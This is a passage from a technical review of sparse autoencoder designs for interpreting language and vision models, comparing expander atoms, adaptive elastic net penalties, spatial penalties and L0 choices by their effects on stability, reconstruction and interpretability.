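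An archetypal SAE, whose atoms must lie in the convex hull of the activations, can fail to learn the true features when they never occur alone. Suppose there are three perpendicular features and every activation contains exactly two of them, each with coefficient 1. The point in the hull most similar to the first feature is (1, ½, ½), and their cosine is only 0.82, so the SAE can't learn that feature's true atom. It could instead use the three possible activations as its atoms. Every run could then learn the same dictionary and reconstruct the data perfectly, but each latent would represent a pair of features. The constraint also doesn't directly increase the encoder's margins, because it applies to the atoms, not the thresholds.

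Mendoza-Smith's *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* instead allows each atom only q non-zero coordinates, at random positions fixed before training, and sets the encoder rows equal to the atoms. The design is mainly meant to save storage, but it also has a recovery guarantee.

The guarantee requires small groups of atoms to overlap little. Any group of s atoms, for s up to 2k, must have non-zero entries in at least (1 − ε)qs different coordinates. Let β be √q times the largest absolute entry in any atom, which is 1 if all the non-zero entries have the same size. If 2β²ε < 1, the dictionary meets the spark condition, which rules out exact ties. OMP is guaranteed to find the right support from noiseless data if the overlap condition holds for groups of up to k + 1 atoms and a stricter inequality, β²ε(2k + 1) < 1, also holds.

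The SAEs in the experiments don't meet these conditions. The main tests on Pythia-70M use 4,096 atoms in 512 coordinates with k = 64. For q = 7, a group of 128 atoms has 896 non-zero entries, but a typical group covers only about 424 coordinates. That makes ε at least 0.53, so 2β²ε is above 1 even in the best case. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorems as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for the trained SAEs.

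Fixed positions could still help by preventing near-duplicates. With q = 7, about 91% of pairs of atoms have no non-zero coordinate in common, so they are exactly perpendicular. Even the pair with the most overlap, out of 8.4 million, probably shares only about four coordinates, which limits its cosine to about 0.57 if the entries have equal size. We therefore expect the lasso to switch between similar atoms less often. But two training runs whose seeds give different positions can't easily learn the same atoms, so a fair retraining test would have to use the same positions in every run.

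| Non-zero coordinates per atom | Relative reconstruction error | Language-model loss recovered | Coherence rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.541 | 0.817 | 2.83 |
| 50 | 0.489 | 0.859 | |
| 200 | 0.415 | 0.902 | 3.72 |
| 512 (ordinary SAE) | 0.342 | 0.947 | 3.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how well Pythia predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, from 0 (as bad as deleting the activation) to 1 (as good as the original). For the interpretability ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o judged 25 latents from each SAE without knowing which SAE they came from. The difference between 3.72 and 3.59 is within the error of about 0.19 on each figure, so the atoms at q = 200 seem just as interpretable, although they reconstruct less well. At q = 7, both scores are clearly worse. The one-step encoder causes part of the reconstruction loss, since OMP reduces the error by 15–25%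 with the same atoms.

Mendoza-Smith also compares the tokens on which latents are active. At q = 7, 81% of latents have no close counterpart in an ordinary SAE, but the figure is already 68% between two ordinary SAEs that differ only in seed. Most of the apparent novelty could therefore come from retraining instability.

### A penalty designed for stability

An SAE's encoder and sparsity penalty affect which dictionary it learns, but no encoder is consistently the most reproducible. Studies differ on whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more reproducible. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the PW-MCC of JumpReLU SAEs was 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

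In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod start from the theory of the lasso. They argue that where atoms overlap, the lasso code changes too abruptly for a one-step encoder to follow, so the encoder stops using some latents altogether. Their *adaptive elastic net* SAE has a one-step ReLU encoder, trained to minimise the average of

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂‖z‖².

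The weights wᵢ adapt to how active each latent has been:

wᵢ = (A_ref/Aᵢ)^γ,

where Aᵢ is a running average of latent i's coefficient and A_ref is the mean of these averages over the most active 5% of latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, γ is 0.5 and the weights can range from 0.01 to 10. A latent with a hundredth of the reference activity gets the maximum weight of 10. All the weights stay at 1 during a warm-up period, so that latents don't die just because they start slowly.

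The weights are meant to remove spurious latents while barely shrinking the coefficients of real ones. Chaudhry and colleagues also argue that the weights keep more latents in use because they penalise highly active latents more. But the formula penalises highly active latents less, which makes it harder for rarely active ones to survive. The squared penalty is a more plausible reason that more latents stay in use, since it spreads weight across similar atoms.

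Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, with the weights fixed, the code minimising this objective moves at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as fast as x. By contrast, they call the lasso's map from activations to codes discontinuous. However, the lasso code is continuous wherever the atoms in the equicorrelation set J are linearly independent, although it can change very quickly.

The squared penalty used on Llama is also too small to change much. With λ₂ = 0.0001, it only guarantees that the code moves at most 35 times as fast as x. For two active atoms with a cosine of 0.99, the lasso code already moves at most 10 times as fast, and the squared penalty reduces this only to 9.8. If x equals the first atom, λ₁ is 0.1 and the weights are 1, the second atom enters the code after x shifts by 0.0058, slightly sooner than the 0.0071 for the lasso.

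A larger λ₂ would have more effect. At λ₂ = 0.01, both atoms are active at that point, with coefficients of 0.61 and 0.28, and it takes a shift of 0.12 to remove one. Keeping both near-duplicates active makes the support more stable but the code less sparse. These results apply to the optimal code, whereas the trained SAE uses a one-step encoder whose margins depend on its learned weights.

### Dead latents, overlap and reconstruction

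Chaudhry and colleagues first test the design on a "spiked" dictionary of 1,024 atoms in 256 coordinates. Each atom mixes a random direction of its own with a direction v that all the atoms share:

dⱼ ∝ √(1 − ρ)·uⱼ + √ρ·v.

At ρ = 0.9, a typical pair of atoms has a cosine of about 0.9. Each activation uses 16 atoms with coefficients between 1 and 3. If every cosine were exactly 0.9 and there were no noise, the lasso could still find the right support, but each inactive atom's slack would be only 0.7% of λ, which makes the test hard.

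The table shows how the results change from TopK to the adaptive elastic net. Maximum coherence is the mutual coherence μ.

| Data | Active latents, approx. | Dead latents | Explained variance | Maximum coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiked dictionary, ρ = 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% → 40.9% | 0.470 → 0.507 | |
| Spiked dictionary, ρ = 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% → 41.0% | 0.547 → 0.665 | |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% → 6.6% | 0.680 → 0.632 | 0.986 → 0.936 |
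| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% → 1.3% | 0.760 → 0.719 | 0.989 → 0.963 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% → 3.1% | 0.904 → 0.854 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% → 55.4% | 0.505 → 0.199 | 1.000 → 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% → 45.0% | 0.580 → 0.400 | 1.000 → 0.862 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% → 39.3% | 0.656 → 0.469 | 1.000 → 0.989 |

On the spiked dictionary, the new design has fewer dead latents and better reconstruction. The true atoms are known, but the comparison doesn't include how well the surviving latents match them. When the atoms are independent (ρ = 0), both designs work well.

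On language models, the new design always reconstructs worse. The drop is moderate on Pythia, but on Llama with about 32 active latents, explained variance falls by 60%. Maximum coherence falls substantially only in that Llama setting, and most of this improvement disappears with 128 active latents. Even a maximum coherence of 0.585 is far too high for the classical recovery condition to cover more than one active atom.

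Maximum coherence describes only the most similar pair of atoms, and typical overlap doesn't always fall with it. On Pythia with about 32 active latents, the 90th percentile of coherence rises from 0.33 to 0.63, while on Llama it falls from 0.31 to 0.14. Chaudhry and colleagues mark both changes as improvements, but if the aim is to keep atoms apart, only the fall on Llama is one.

The comparison of dead latents probably overstates the elastic net's advantage, because the TopK SAEs were trained without the extra loss that most researchers would include to revive dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues left this loss out of every SAE to isolate the effect of the design.

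These experiments don't show a trade-off between interpretability and stability, because they measure neither directly. Chaudhry and colleagues leave human interpretability to future work. They repeat the Pythia runs with three seeds but compare summary statistics rather than individual latents. Lower overlap isn't a reliable substitute for a retraining test, because Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms were more likely to reappear.

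### Encouraging neighbouring codes to agree

A penalty can also compare the codes of different activations. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, observe that SAEs for image models often encode neighbouring patches of one object with different atoms. The usual training objective does not penalise this because it scores each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches along with their codes leaves the total loss unchanged.

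*Spatial-SAE* splits each code z = s + r into a smooth part s and a local part r. For neighbouring patches i and j, it adds a penalty proportional to ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖². If the smooth part of each patch uses one latent with coefficient 1, the squared difference is 0 when the patches share that latent and 2 when they don't. A second penalty discourages r from duplicating s, which leaves r to describe edges and small objects.

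This design recovers the true concepts better than an ordinary SAE in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On the image model DINOv2, it makes the latents more interpretable for all four types of SAE that Mencattini and colleagues test. Reconstruction gets worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

The results suggest that interpretability and one form of stability can improve together, because nearby patches of an object produce similar activations, which should get similar codes. But the training objective directly rewards giving nearby patches similar codes. Testing whether the supports are also more stable would require shifting the activations or rewording a caption-like input to a multimodal model, and separately comparing agreement between seeds.

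### How many latents should be active

*Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, shows that when L0 is too low, the training objective favors learning the wrong atoms. An SAE that can't activate every feature present can reduce its error by mixing correlated features into one latent. Yet papers often plot reconstruction against L0 as if any point on the curve were a reasonable choice.

For example, suppose two perpendicular features each have coefficient 1 when active, feature 2 is present on half of the activations that contain feature 1, and the SAE can use only one latent. If the latent's atom equals feature 1, the average squared error on these activations is 0.5. Tilting the atom 32° towards feature 2 reduces the error to 0.19. The best tilt is smaller when the features occur together less often, but it is zero only if they never do.

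Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start an SAE at the correct solution for five perpendicular features, two of which are active on average, and set its L0 to 1.8. One feature is positively correlated with the other four, and training moves the SAE away from the correct solution by adding a component of that feature to the latents for those four. If the correlation is negative, the added component is negative too. A latent for French poetry could therefore acquire a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

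In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the trained SAE has a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore make the wrong SAE look better. All the features in these tests are perpendicular, so low coherence between the true features doesn't prevent the problem. Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but many latents remain correct.

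Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features. They compute the inner product of every activation with every atom and sort the results from largest to smallest. Their score is the value at position N·B, where B is the number of activations and N is usually about half the number of latents. Most features are absent from any given activation, so clean atoms should give a value near zero, while mixed atoms give a larger one. On the synthetic data, both this score and the average absolute cosine between atoms are lowest at the true L0.

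On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this score is lowest for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 200 to 250. Classifiers that use only a few latents also perform best in roughly this range, across more than 100 tasks. These latents therefore probably correspond better to concepts people use, though no one rated their explanations. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 have an L0 below 100.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seem cleaner than at 200, while others are more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs perform much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, probably because they learn a separate threshold for each latent.

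### Is the right L0 also the most stable?

Evidence from language models suggests that a lower L0 is better for reproducibility across retraining. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with k between 20 and 640. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were both most reproducible at k = 80, well below the 200 to 250 from *Sparse but Wrong*. On Pythia-160M, k = 20 was the most reproducible, and it was the lowest value they tried. Lim and colleagues also found fewer stable latents as k increased.

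This suggests a trade-off, but the two Gemma studies used dictionaries of different widths, and neither ran the other's tests. Dictionaries with a low L0 could also be reproducible because every seed mixes the same correlated features.

On synthetic data, Song and colleagues find that recovery of the true atoms peaks when k equals the true number of active atoms. They argue that agreement between runs should peak there too, and recommend choosing k by that agreement. In their test, each activation has 8 coordinates and combines 8 of 40 atoms. Any 8 linearly independent atoms can reconstruct such an activation exactly, so the test is a poor guide to how a language-model SAE behaves.

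Two SAEs with the same final L0 can also learn different dictionaries, depending on whether L0 was lowered or raised during training. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with an L0 of 20 and lower it to the correct value of 11, the SAE learns the right features, but when they start at 2 and raise it to 11, many latents stay wrong.

Support stability is harder to predict. If pre-activations follow a normal distribution and a dictionary has 32,768 latents, the number of latents that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 switches on or off is about 2.5% of the number active at k = 80, and 2.2% at k = 225. By this estimate, L0 hardly matters for random noise, but it could matter more when the input changes. In the example with the tilted atom, the score from an encoder row equal to the atom would fall by 0.53 whenever feature 2 disappeared, even if feature 1 stayed the same, while the score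 of a latent that responds only to feature 1 would not change.

Correct features should therefore make supports more stable when people add or remove context, but none of these studies tests that prediction. A direct test would involve training SAEs at several L0 values with several seeds, then measuring classifier performance, agreement between seeds, and latents lost to rewording, all on the same SAEs.

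### Where a trade-off has evidence behind it

Better reconstruction clearly conflicts with some of the other goals. Spatial-SAEs are more interpretable but reconstruct less well, and the adaptive elastic net keeps more latents in use but explains less variance. The evidence that interpretability conflicts with stability is much weaker. The closest case is the identifiable SAEs, where the version whose codes agreed most across seeds scored lowest on three of four benchmark measures, although some differences were tiny. For Matryoshka training and L0, the evidence on interpretability and the evidence on stability come from different experiments. For archetypal SAEs, the trade-off is only predicted from the constraint.

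There is also some evidence that interpretability and stability can go together. Latents with more similar atoms across seeds have more similar explanations. On synthetic data, a TopK SAE with the right width and sparsity is both accurate and reproducible.

Arrows in the table show the effect of each change. A blank cell means that none of the experiments above measured that effect.

| Design choice | Support stability | Retraining stability | Reconstruction | Interpretability |
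|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | Top latents kept after a synonym: 71.5% → 68.7% (Gemma 2 9B) | Fewer shared latents | | |
| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK | Similar losses after adjectives, in different models | PW-MCC: 0.77 → 0.63 (Pythia-160M) | | Less absorption, measured separately |
| Archetypal atoms | | Expected to improve | Expected to get worse | |
| Expander atoms, q = 200 | | | Relative error: 0.342 → 0.415 | Rating: 3.59 → 3.72, within error |
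| Expander atoms, q = 7 | | | Relative error: 0.342 → 0.541 | Rating: 3.59 → 2.83 |
| ReLU instead of TopK | | Studies disagree | Explained variance: 0.892 → 0.833 (GPT-2) | |
| Adaptive elastic net instead of TopK | | | Explained variance: 0.505 → 0.199 (Llama, L0 about 32) | |
| Negative coefficients in TopK | | IoU: 0.398 → 0.631 (Pythia-160M) | Squared error: 0.166 → 0.177 | Slightly lower benchmark scores |
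| Hidden layer in the encoder | | | | Explanation F1: about 0.6 → 0.83 (GPT-2 small) |
| Spatial penalty | | | Worse, mostly in fine detail | Better on DINOv2 |
| L0 of about 200 instead of 80 | | Probably lower (Gemma 2 2B) | | Better classifiers from a few latents |
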